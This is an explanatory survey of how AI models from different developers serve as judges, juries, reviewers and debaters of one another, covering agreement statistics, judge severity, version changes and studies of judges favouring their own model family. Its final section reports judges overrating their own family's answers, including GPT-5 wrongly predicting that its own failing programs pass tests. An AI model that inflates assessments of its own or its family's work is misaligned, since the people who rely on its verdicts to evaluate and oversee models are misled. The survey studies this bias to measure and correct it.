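# AI models from different developers as judges, reviewers and debaters of one another

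## What a cross-model pipeline is and how its results are measured

In a cross-model pipeline, large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) from two or more developers work on the same task. One model may write an answer and another criticise it, several may score it, or several may write their own answers and argue over them. Developers use these pipelines to rank models, to check text before a customer reads it and to choose material for training new models. They hope that models from different companies make different mistakes, so that they can catch each other's errors.

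Researchers began using models as judges because chatbot answers were hard to grade by other means. Older tests of language models asked for short answers, which a simple program could check against a key. Chatbots also write emails, summaries and explanations, which usually have no key, and human ratings of such text are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, therefore examined strong language models as stand-ins for human raters, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". Programs that only compare wording are poor graders even when a key exists. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, noticed that a word-matching check marked some models down for writing dates in British or Canadian format when the key used the American one. A judge model can recognise that the two formats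 give the same date, and it can give reasons for its verdict.

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Members of a family can differ widely in size and price. It is not always clear which models belong to the same family. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) sorts models by developer and generation, which puts Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 in separate classes, although sorting by developer alone would put them together. Vicuna, a chatbot that Zheng and colleagues made by training Meta's LLaMA further, is harder to classify because two groups contributed to its training.

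### Four designs

The example below uses one question and three models, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. If a landlord cuts a rent by 20% and raises it by 20% a year later, is the rent back where it started? It isn't, because a rent of 100 falls to 80 and then rises to 96. Current models rarely get arithmetic this simple wrong, so the mistakes described below are made up.

In the simplest design, one model writes and another reviews. The GPT model drafts "Yes, the two changes cancel out." The Claude model is given the question and the draft, is told to look for faults, and replies that the second 20% applies to a smaller sum. Then the GPT model revises its draft, the Claude model rewrites it, or a person decides which model is right. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a commercial version, in which GPT generates a research report and Claude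 reviews it before delivery. A reviewer can also lead a writer to abandon a correct draft, so a fair measurement has to count the errors the reviewer introduces as well as those it removes.

A jury scores an answer without changing it. Suppose a student writes "No, it is now 4% lower" and shows no working. All three models receive the question and the student's answer, and none sees another's verdict. Claude gives 9 out of 10, GPT gives 8, and Gemini, which deducts points for the missing working, gives 5. A fixed rule then combines the scores. The mean is 7.3 and the median is 8. With a pass mark of 6, the answer passes by two votes to one. Verga and colleagues used a jury of small models from three families. They took a vote on right-or-wrong verdicts and averaged scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

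In peer review, the models that wrote the answers also grade them. All three models answer the landlord's question, and each then compares the answers in pairs. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) describes this arrangement with GPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as both contestants and reviewers. If every reviewer sees all three pairs in both orders, one question produces 18 verdicts, and in 12 of them the reviewer is comparing its own answer with another model's. A designer can discard those 12, which leaves only one reviewer for each pair, or keep them and give some reviewers more weight than others, as Li and colleagues did.

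Debate lets the answers themselves change. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set the pattern in early experiments that relied mostly on copies of one model. Every model first answers alone. Each then receives the other models' answers along with a request for an updated response, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, after which a majority vote usually settles the matter. In the rent example, Claude and Gemini begin with "no" and GPT with "yes". GPT reads two correct calculations in the second round and changes its answer. The traffic can run the other way as well, when a model with the right answer gives it up after reading a wrong one. (Safety researchers also use "debate" for a contest in which two models defend opposite sides before a judge. That is a different procedure.)

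### Two opposed expectations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the intuition behind mixing model families, which is that models from different providers, trained on different data, should make different errors, so a majority vote among them should be robust. The reasoning goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror decides a yes-or-no question correctly more often than not, and the jurors err independently, then a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time, and nine produce one about 95% of the time. This gain depends on independence, because if the nine always failed on the same items, their majority would still be right only 75% of the time.

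Mixing judges from different developers should also dilute favouritism. Suppose a jury averages the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini judges, and each judge adds 1.5 points to answers from its own family. A Claude answer gets the bonus from only one of the three judges, so its average rises by half a point. GPT and Gemini answers gain the same half point, so the bonus doesn't affect the order among the three families. An answer from a fourth developer's model would get no bonus and would still be at a half-point disadvantage.

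The opposite expectation is that models from different developers apply different standards, so a mixed jury adds disagreement without adding accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that using several judges may introduce more variability if nobody has aligned them with one another. In the rent example, the Gemini judge took off points for missing working while the other two scored the result, so an average of the three mixes correctness and presentation in proportions no one chose. Differences in severity (how harshly a judge scores regardless of the answer's quality) do less harm when every judge scores every answer, because they don't change the ranking of the averaged scores. They can still move an answer above or below a pass mark. When each judge scores only some of the answers, an answer's score and rank also depend on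 which judge scores it.

One can test whether two judges differ by chance or because they apply different standards. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares how much scores vary across ten runs of the same judging with how much they vary between different judge models on the same answers. If the variation between models is clearly larger, rerunning the judges will not remove the difference.

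Both expectations could be correct. The judges in a mixed jury could often disagree about tone and completeness but still accept the same false statements, so the jury would provide little protection against factual errors.

### Verdicts, accuracy and agreement

A judge can work pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise judging, it gives a single answer a score or a pass; a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison becomes laborious as the number of models grows. Going from 3 models to 20 raises the number of pairs from 3 to 190. Pointwise scores, they add, may miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.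 That makes pointwise scoring riskier for a pipeline that mixes judges. A pairwise verdict, however, may depend on which answer comes first. The cautious remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Judging whether a verdict is right requires a reference label, which is an answer or human judgment that the researchers treat as correct. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. The label for the rent question comes from arithmetic, while the label for a letter of condolence comes from people, commonly from a majority of several raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that such a pooled label conceals how far the raters disagreed. The paper also reports a matched human baseline beside each judge's figure, because an uneven comparison can make a judge look as good as a human or better. Some scores also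 leave out hard cases by design. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), "exact match" is the share of verdicts that agree with the human label, and for pairwise comparisons it excludes every item that the humans called a tie.

Raw percentages of agreement flatter judges whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, as when most answers in a safety test are harmless. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84. The full count must then look like this:

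| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two judges who handed out 90 passes each at random, without reading anything, would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree on 82% of answers. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two judges, asks how much of the remaining room the real judges filled:

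κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the table, each judge failed ten answers, but only two of those were the same, and choosing the ten at random would have given one shared failure on average. A kappa of 0.11 is therefore a fair description. If the judges had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

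Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, can mislead because it depends on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53, or 88%. Almost all the dogs passed, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, with agreement still at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas from tests with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting a chance-corrected figure as the main result, with the raw figure beside it.

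Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges, missing verdicts and numerical scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For scores on a scale, disagreement is usually measured as the squared distance, so 7 and 8 count as much closer than 2 and 8. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls when one judge is consistently harsher than another. If one judge gives three answers 6, 7 and 8 and another gives them 5, 6 and 7, their scores correlate perfectly, but alpha is about 0.55.

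Neither coefficient measures accuracy when computed between judges. If two judges accept the same wrong answer, they agree, so their shared error does not lower kappa. Detecting it requires comparing their verdicts with reference labels.

### Four comparisons

A claim that a mixed jury or a debate "improves accuracy" is incomplete unless it says what the result is compared with. Suppose three judges from three families are right on 70%, 75% and 86% of a set of labelled answers, and their majority verdict is right on 82%. The jury is then five points above its average member but four points below its best. Kohli notes that a jury tends to beat its average member because the quirks of single judges average out. Beating the best member is much harder. Even if these three judges erred independently, their majority would be right only about 87% of the time. Comparing a jury with its best member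 is also slightly unfair, because identifying that member requires labelled answers, and its score on the set used to pick it may be partly luck.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of mixing families. That requires comparing the mixed jury with a single-family jury, which consists of several models from one developer or one model that judges several times. SE-Jury, one of the methods in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, collects separate verdicts from different judging strategies on the same base model. Such repetition reduces random errors even without mixing families. If a single-family jury reached 81% in the example, one of the five points would be attributable to mixing families. The members should also be about equally strong, or the mixed jury may win simply because it contains a better model.

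Debate needs a further control because it produces so many answers. Three models that debate for three rounds write nine answers between them, so comparing the result with a single answer compares nine attempts with one. A majority vote over the first answers, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines as the baseline without interaction, still uses only three. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers by pairing each three-model, three-round debate with a majority vote over nine separate answers. When the team was mixed, the nine came from the same models in the same proportions, so only the exchange of arguments differed. Drawing all nine from the best member instead tests whether including the weaker models helped.

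In the rent example, the debate ends in unanimity, but the vote over the first answers was already correct, since Claude and Gemini outvoted GPT before any of them read the others' answers. A debate that only ties with a vote over the same number of answers has also used more tokens (the fragments of text by which developers usually charge), because each debater has to read what the others wrote from the second round on.

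## How judges from different developers apply different standards

When two judges give the same answer different scores, one of them may be harsher with every answer, or it may dislike something about this one. The gap may also be luck that a second run would remove. A simple additive model keeps these explanations apart:

score = overall mean + quality of the answer − severity of the judge + judge-by-answer interaction + noise

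Quality is how far an answer scores above the average answer when all judges count equally. Severity is how far a judge's scores fall below the average judge's, so a lenient judge has negative severity. The interaction is what remains for one judge and one answer after subtracting those effects, and noise is the variation between repeated runs. This way of dividing up a score comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, uses the theory to separate errors that reorder the answers, such as interactions, from errors that move all the scores up or down, such as severity.

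*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian legal benchmark, had four AI judges score 23 language models on written examinations for aspiring magistrates. The table gives the average scores out of 10 that two of the judges gave to GPT-4.1 and to Sabiá-4, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI.

| | GPT-5.1 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.68 | 5.73 | 5.21 |
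| Sabiá-4 | 4.46 | 5.60 | 5.03 |
| GPT-4.1's lead | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored both GPT-4.1 and Sabiá-4 about 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.1 did. This doesn't affect the models' order when both judges score both models, because each model's average includes the same stricter judge and the same more lenient one. But if a developer halved the cost by having GPT-5.1 score only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro score only Sabiá-4, GPT-4.1 would get 4.68 and Sabiá-4 would get 5.60. Sabiá-4 would win by 0.92 points, although all four judges in the study preferred GPT-4.1.

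The interaction remains in both arrangements. It is small in the table, where the judges disagree only over whether GPT-4.1 leads by 0.22 or 0.13. But if a third judge shared the other two's view of quality and took 1.5 points off GPT-4.1's answers because of their style, GPT-4.1's average would fall by half a point and it would drop behind Sabiá-4, even if all three judges scored everything. Adding more judges would reduce the effect, but it would disappear only if some of them favored GPT-4.1's style.

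Simple addition fits badly when a scale has few steps and some are harder to climb than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) therefore applies a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners, to scores from 1 to 5 for summaries:

log (probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold of the step

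In this model, each extra unit of severity divides the odds that a judge gives the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7, whichever summary the judge is reading. The model has a separate term for the criterion because high scores may be harder to earn for, say, relevance than for fluency. It has no interaction term, so a judge's particular likes and dislikes are included in its errors.

### How much severity varies

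Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how severely LLM judges grade, using 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Twelve models from four providers scored every essay three times. On a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays on average 30 points higher than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The two models' correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. Developers often use this correlation to choose a judge, but it doesn't reflect such differences in severity.

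Human markers can be much closer to each other than AI models are. On one set of English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the score range on average, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. A range naturally widens with more judges, but the standard deviation of the models' severities was also 8 to 15 times as large as the human pair's.

Differences between the Portuguese essays made up 57% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' severity made up 17%, the judge-by-essay interaction 14%, and variation between repeated runs 8%. The judge can matter even more when all the answers are good. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports score variances for MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions (Zheng et al., 2023). For Claude's answers, the variance was 0.43 between judges and 0.39 between questions. For Qwen's answers, which scored lower on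 average, it was 0.95 between judges and 1.53 between questions.

When the pass mark is fixed, a severe judge wrongly fails some essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A single severity figure for each judge is also only an approximation, because the gap between its scores and the humans' can vary with the quality of the essay. The models gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Some of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because an essay with an unluckily low human score tends to do better with any second marker. Sunkavalli removed the artefact on the English essays by sorting them with one human's scores and measuring the gap against the other's. The pattern remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on the third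 and reversed on the fourth.

Judges from the same developer aren't always similarly severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 56 points below the human markers, closer to every Amazon, Meta and Qwen judge in the study than to its own successor, Sonnet 4.6. Developers may differ more in which answers their models rate highly. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) adjusted the scores of five open-weight judges for the way each used the scale, and found that they then disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them. Five judges are a small sample to generalise from, but the result suggests that replacing a harsh judge with a milder one from another developer may change how the answers rank as well as how high they score.

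### Tastes that more questions do not average out

Some judge models penalise citations more than others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) had four open-weight models choose between answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 pairs in both orders, and estimated how each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, and by 2.1 points with Llama. With human researchers, it fell by 3.5 points. The number of citations had no significant effect on the choices of Gemma or Qwen, both of which strongly favoured longer answers. A writer that cites heavily would therefore do much worse with Skywork than with Gemma, however lenient either judge was in general.

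A natural response to erratic verdicts is to add more test questions. Anand shows why that has a limit, using about 350,000 judgments from nine judges on 42 main systems (14 models, each with three different prompts). Reliability in this analysis is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between the systems. With a single judge, it approaches the following ceiling as the number of questions grows:

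ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of the system-by-judge interaction)

A judge's odd reaction to one answer averages out over hundreds of questions, but a standing dislike of one system's style affects every question, and only adding more judges reduces its effect. The formula omits how severe each judge is because the same judge scores every system. For six current judges from two families, the ceiling on MT-Bench questions was 0.80, so the judges' tastes produced about a quarter as much variance as the real differences between systems. The ceiling was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three question sets. On MT-Bench, it fell to 0.60 when the panel also included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of one of the six.

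Pairwise judging seems to avoid most of the problem, because a judge that only picks a winner can't give harsh scores. When four judges compared systems with a fixed opponent instead of scoring them from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The test also covered only 11 systems, and some were far better than others. Hou and colleagues found that judges have strong individual preferences in pairwise choices too, so a pairwise format probably helps less when two answers are close in quality.

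### Similar accuracy with different mistakes

Judges with similar accuracy can still apply different standards. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judges, built by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge used verified solutions to decide whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions were correct. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

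The judges were unanimous on 429 of the 600 items. At least 90% of them agreed on another 124 (the near-agreement items), and the remaining 47 were ambiguous. Changing only the model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on the ambiguous items, or about 17 of the 47, and 6.2% of those on the near-agreement items, or about 8 of the 124. That makes roughly 25 changed verdicts in 600, or 4%, so judges can disagree on more than a third of the ambiguous items and still all have high accuracy.

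The study's measure of leniency can vary even more, because it is the share of a judge's errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer, regardless of how many errors the judge made. On the near-agreement items, leniency was 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b, and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The figure for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence, since it is based on only 5 errors in 744 verdicts. There is stronger evidence of a difference between GPT-5.6 Terra, which wrongly rejected 57 answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which wrongly accepted 27. This difference may partly reflect family preference, since a Gemini model wrote the answers.

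This difference matters to anyone who uses the verdicts to measure a model's accuracy. Suppose two judges each misjudge 18 of 600 answers, so that both are 97% accurate. If one accepts 18 wrong answers and the other rejects 18 right ones, their estimates of the model's accuracy will be six percentage points apart. The wording of the instructions can also change how lenient judges are. Across all 60 judges and all items, leniency was 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

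The accuracy figures warrant some caution because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' own majority verdict as the reference label for all but the 47 ambiguous items. A unanimous mistake would therefore have counted as correct.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges from nine providers with independent labels and found much larger differences. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that matched the human choice, exceeded its Cohen's kappa by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance can't account for the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The kappa, unlike the raw figure, appears to include cases that humans judged to be ties, so some of the gap probably comes from judges that miss those ties.

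The order of the judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama's was 15.) On MT-Bench, small differences in kappa make large differences in rank, since all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's 0.28 is clearly poor. A judge that matches human preferences about as well as the other judges do may still be bad at finding errors.

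### Agreement depends on the criterion

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges from five developers answered the same yes-or-no questions about responses written by GPT-4o mini. On English requests about violence and similar harms, the judges agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. Alpha was 0.78 for helpfulness, 0.60 for safety and only 0.03 for cultural sensitivity, which can mean different things, whereas a refusal is visible in the text. When the researchers read Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations in English and Hindi, they found that even this one judge interpreted cultural sensitivity inconsistently, with readings ranging from the mere presence of cultural cues to signs of stereotyping.

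For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha on safety was −0.04, although 74% of the paired verdicts matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. This disagreement is about policy, and the study had no human labels to show which judge was right.

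*MÖVE* tested whether judges disagree merely because some are harsher. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same 200 outputs for each criterion. If they differed only in harshness, they should still rank the outputs similarly, and their rank correlations should be much higher than alpha, a measure of agreement that falls when one judge is harsher than another. For faithfulness to a source text, alpha was 0.51 and the average rank correlation was only 0.55. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

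In the disputed cases, the judges interpreted "faithful" differently. GPT-4o mini rejected an answer unless the source stated the causal link outright, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. Agreement was highest on the factual correctness of short answers to questions, with an alpha of 0.68. It fell to 0.55 on the factual correctness of summaries, because judges can disagree more about what counts as an accurate summary of a source.

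### Why rankings can survive

In the Brazilian study by Pires and colleagues, four judges from three developers ranked the 23 models almost identically. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.984. The judges still disagreed about how good the models were, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the highest score of the four to 19 of the 23.

Those offsets did not harm the rankings because every judge scored every answer. The rankings also compare averages over 74 examination questions, so a judge's odd reaction to a single answer had little influence. The correlations in *MÖVE* are for single outputs, where such reactions are not averaged out. W = 0.984 for systems is therefore compatible with a rank correlation of 0.55 for individual outputs.

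The models' average scores also differed greatly, from 1.82 to 6.97. Claude Opus 4.5's lowest score from any judge was 5.89 and GPT-4.1's highest was 5.73, so no choice among these judges could have reversed their order. Where the gaps were small, the judges disagreed about the order. Kimi K2 Thinking and Maritaca's Sabiazinho-4 were 0.08 points apart on average, but GPT-5.1 scored Kimi higher, by 3.91 to 3.65, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Sabiazinho-4 higher, by 4.39 to 4.26. A developer choosing between leading models faces small gaps like this. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, differences between them accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

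The four AI judges in *Magis-Bench*, the Brazilian study, had the examiners' official marking schemes, which left less to their own standards. As a check, GPT-5.2 wrote answers with the marking schemes in view, and the judges gave them an average of 9.96 out of 10. Anand found a similar benefit on MT-Bench, where replacing a generic scoring instruction with the benchmark's own template, 10-point scale and reference answers raised the single-judge ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80. Still, no human examiner graded the answers in *Magis-Bench*. *Magis-Bench* warns that the judges could agree because they all reward formal or wordy writing, or all miss the same legal errors.

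### Replacing a judge

Full crossing protects a ranking only while the judges stay the same. Developers update models often, and a new version may apply a different standard under nearly the same name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same ENEM essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
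| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, scores would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Scores shifted by more than chance would explain in all five pairs of model versions. Agreement with the human scores also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, so the updates did more than raise or lower every score by the same amount. Keeping the old judge isn't always possible, since Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

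Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the difficulty of explaining why a system's score moves after a change of judge. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or be weak on a particular type of question, or the software may be reading its output differently. They tested eight judges on four sets of labelled answers. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a statistically robust gain, raising accuracy on one adversarial set from 46% to 62%. Successive releases of MiniMax M2 differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant.

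The MiniMax result is consistent with the large shifts on the essays. Three of the four sets used pairwise choices, where a judge's severity has no effect, and two judges with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. No judge was best on all four sets, so a newer judge may be better at one task and worse at another.

Readers of published results often can't tell whether a judge has changed. In an audit of papers that use a judge to compare systems, Anand found that 91% named the judge model but only 39% gave a fixed version. A team that runs its own pipeline can check for changes by giving the same essays to the old and new versions. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions needed about 100 essays.

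## Favouring answers from one's own model family

A judge model may favour an answer because of who wrote it, in addition to having general severity and tastes that apply to every answer. Self-preference is undeserved extra support for the judge's own text, and family preference is the same for text by other models from its family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured both. In one task, they asked GPT-5 whether programs would pass particular tests and compared its answers with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on 38% of the tests that its own programs failed. The figure was about 22% for programs by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, and averaged 2% for programs by models from other developers.

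Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 is a strong programmer and its rare mistakes may be too subtle for any judge to catch. But when the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to wrongly pass its own program.

### Why the obvious measure fails

A judge rating its own model family above others is not enough to show favouritism, because a strong family deserves high marks from every judge, including its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text, acknowledges that it did not control for the quality of the answers.

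*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which comparing only the two competing models' verdicts would wrongly suggest mild self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, while the Llama judge awarded Qwen 50.0%. Three judges from other families awarded Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen had, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

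### Comparing judges on the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how to separate family preference from quality when judges compare answers in pairs. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 (from the Chinese company 01.AI), giving six pairs of answers to each of 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw text it had written.

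The researchers averaged the two orders. An answer scored 1 if it won both times, 0 if it lost both times and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. Since each comparison shares out exactly one point, every judge's average support is 0.5. Support therefore follows a simpler version of the additive model for scores, with no severity term:

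support from judge j for family c = 0.5 + strength of c + interaction between j and c

The strength of a model family is used in place of the quality of an individual answer. If a judge favours its own family, the interaction term for that judge and family should be positive. Strengths sum to zero over the families, and interactions sum to zero over the judges and over the families.

The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. If f is above average by some amount, the other three must together be below average by the same amount, or a third of it each. The gap is therefore 4/3 of the amount:

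own family − other families, same judge = 4/3 × (strength of f + interaction of f's judge with f)

A strong family will make its judge look biased even if the interaction is zero. The remedy is to hold the family fixed and change the judge. Strength then appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels:

own judge − other judges, same family = 4/3 × interaction of f's judge with f

The table gives both measures for the four families. The second column and the obvious measures for Gemma and Llama can be calculated because each judge's support averages 0.5.

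| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the others | Other judges' support for it | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

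When each family's answers are compared across judges, Qwen and Yi both gain 7.6 percentage points from their own family's judge. The obvious measure of bias makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's perfectly fair, because it follows the strength of the families' answers almost exactly (correlation 0.95), and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average gain over the four families is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this gain comes from rival judges favouring their own families, since Qwen loses wins when Yi's judge favours Yi. Measured against the average of all four judges, a judge's extra support for its own family is about 5 points.

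The correction assumes that, without favouritism, all the judges would see the same differences in quality. A judge that guessed would give every family 0.5. If Yi's judge did that, Yi would show a lift of 7.9 points without any favouritism, because the other judges gave it 0.421. The observed lift was 7.6 points. Similarly, an unusually discerning Qwen judge would give more wins to a strong family such as Qwen. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because the other judges put Gemma below average, at 0.459, and its own judge put it above average, at 0.543. A judge's skill at telling good answers from bad can change how far a family scores from the average, but it can't move a family from below average to above it.

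### Order effects in the same study

Many of the verdicts may be guesses, because the judges picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Random error alone cannot explain a judge changing its verdict more than 50% of the time when the order of the answers is swapped. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p in either order, its verdict changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 50% when p is one half. A judge that always picks the first answer names a different winner every time the order changes. Under a simple model in which the judge ignores the content, Gemma's rate corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

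The judges saw each pair in both orders, and when a judge's verdict changed, each answer got half a point. This keeps position bias from being counted as family preference. But it also discards any real family preference on those pairs, so the 6.7-point lift may be too low. On the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as a corrected figure, because those pairs are a selected group in which Qwen, the most consistent judge, counts for much more than Gemma.

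The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the main analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen's judge from the main analysis cut the lift from 6.7 points to 3.7.

### Human labels and predictable text

A judge's support for its own family could still reflect quality that the other judges overlooked. To check this, three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under rules they had set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Among the 248 of these with complete data, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.45, or 1.47 after adjusting for the human verdict. Quality as the annotators saw it therefore doesn't explain the effect, but they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48), so the check could have missed small differences.

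Judges may also favour answers from their own family because the text is more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and text that it predicts easily has low "perplexity". *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges overrated low-perplexity answers whether or not they had written them. If so, a judge could favour its own family's answers without recognising where they came from.

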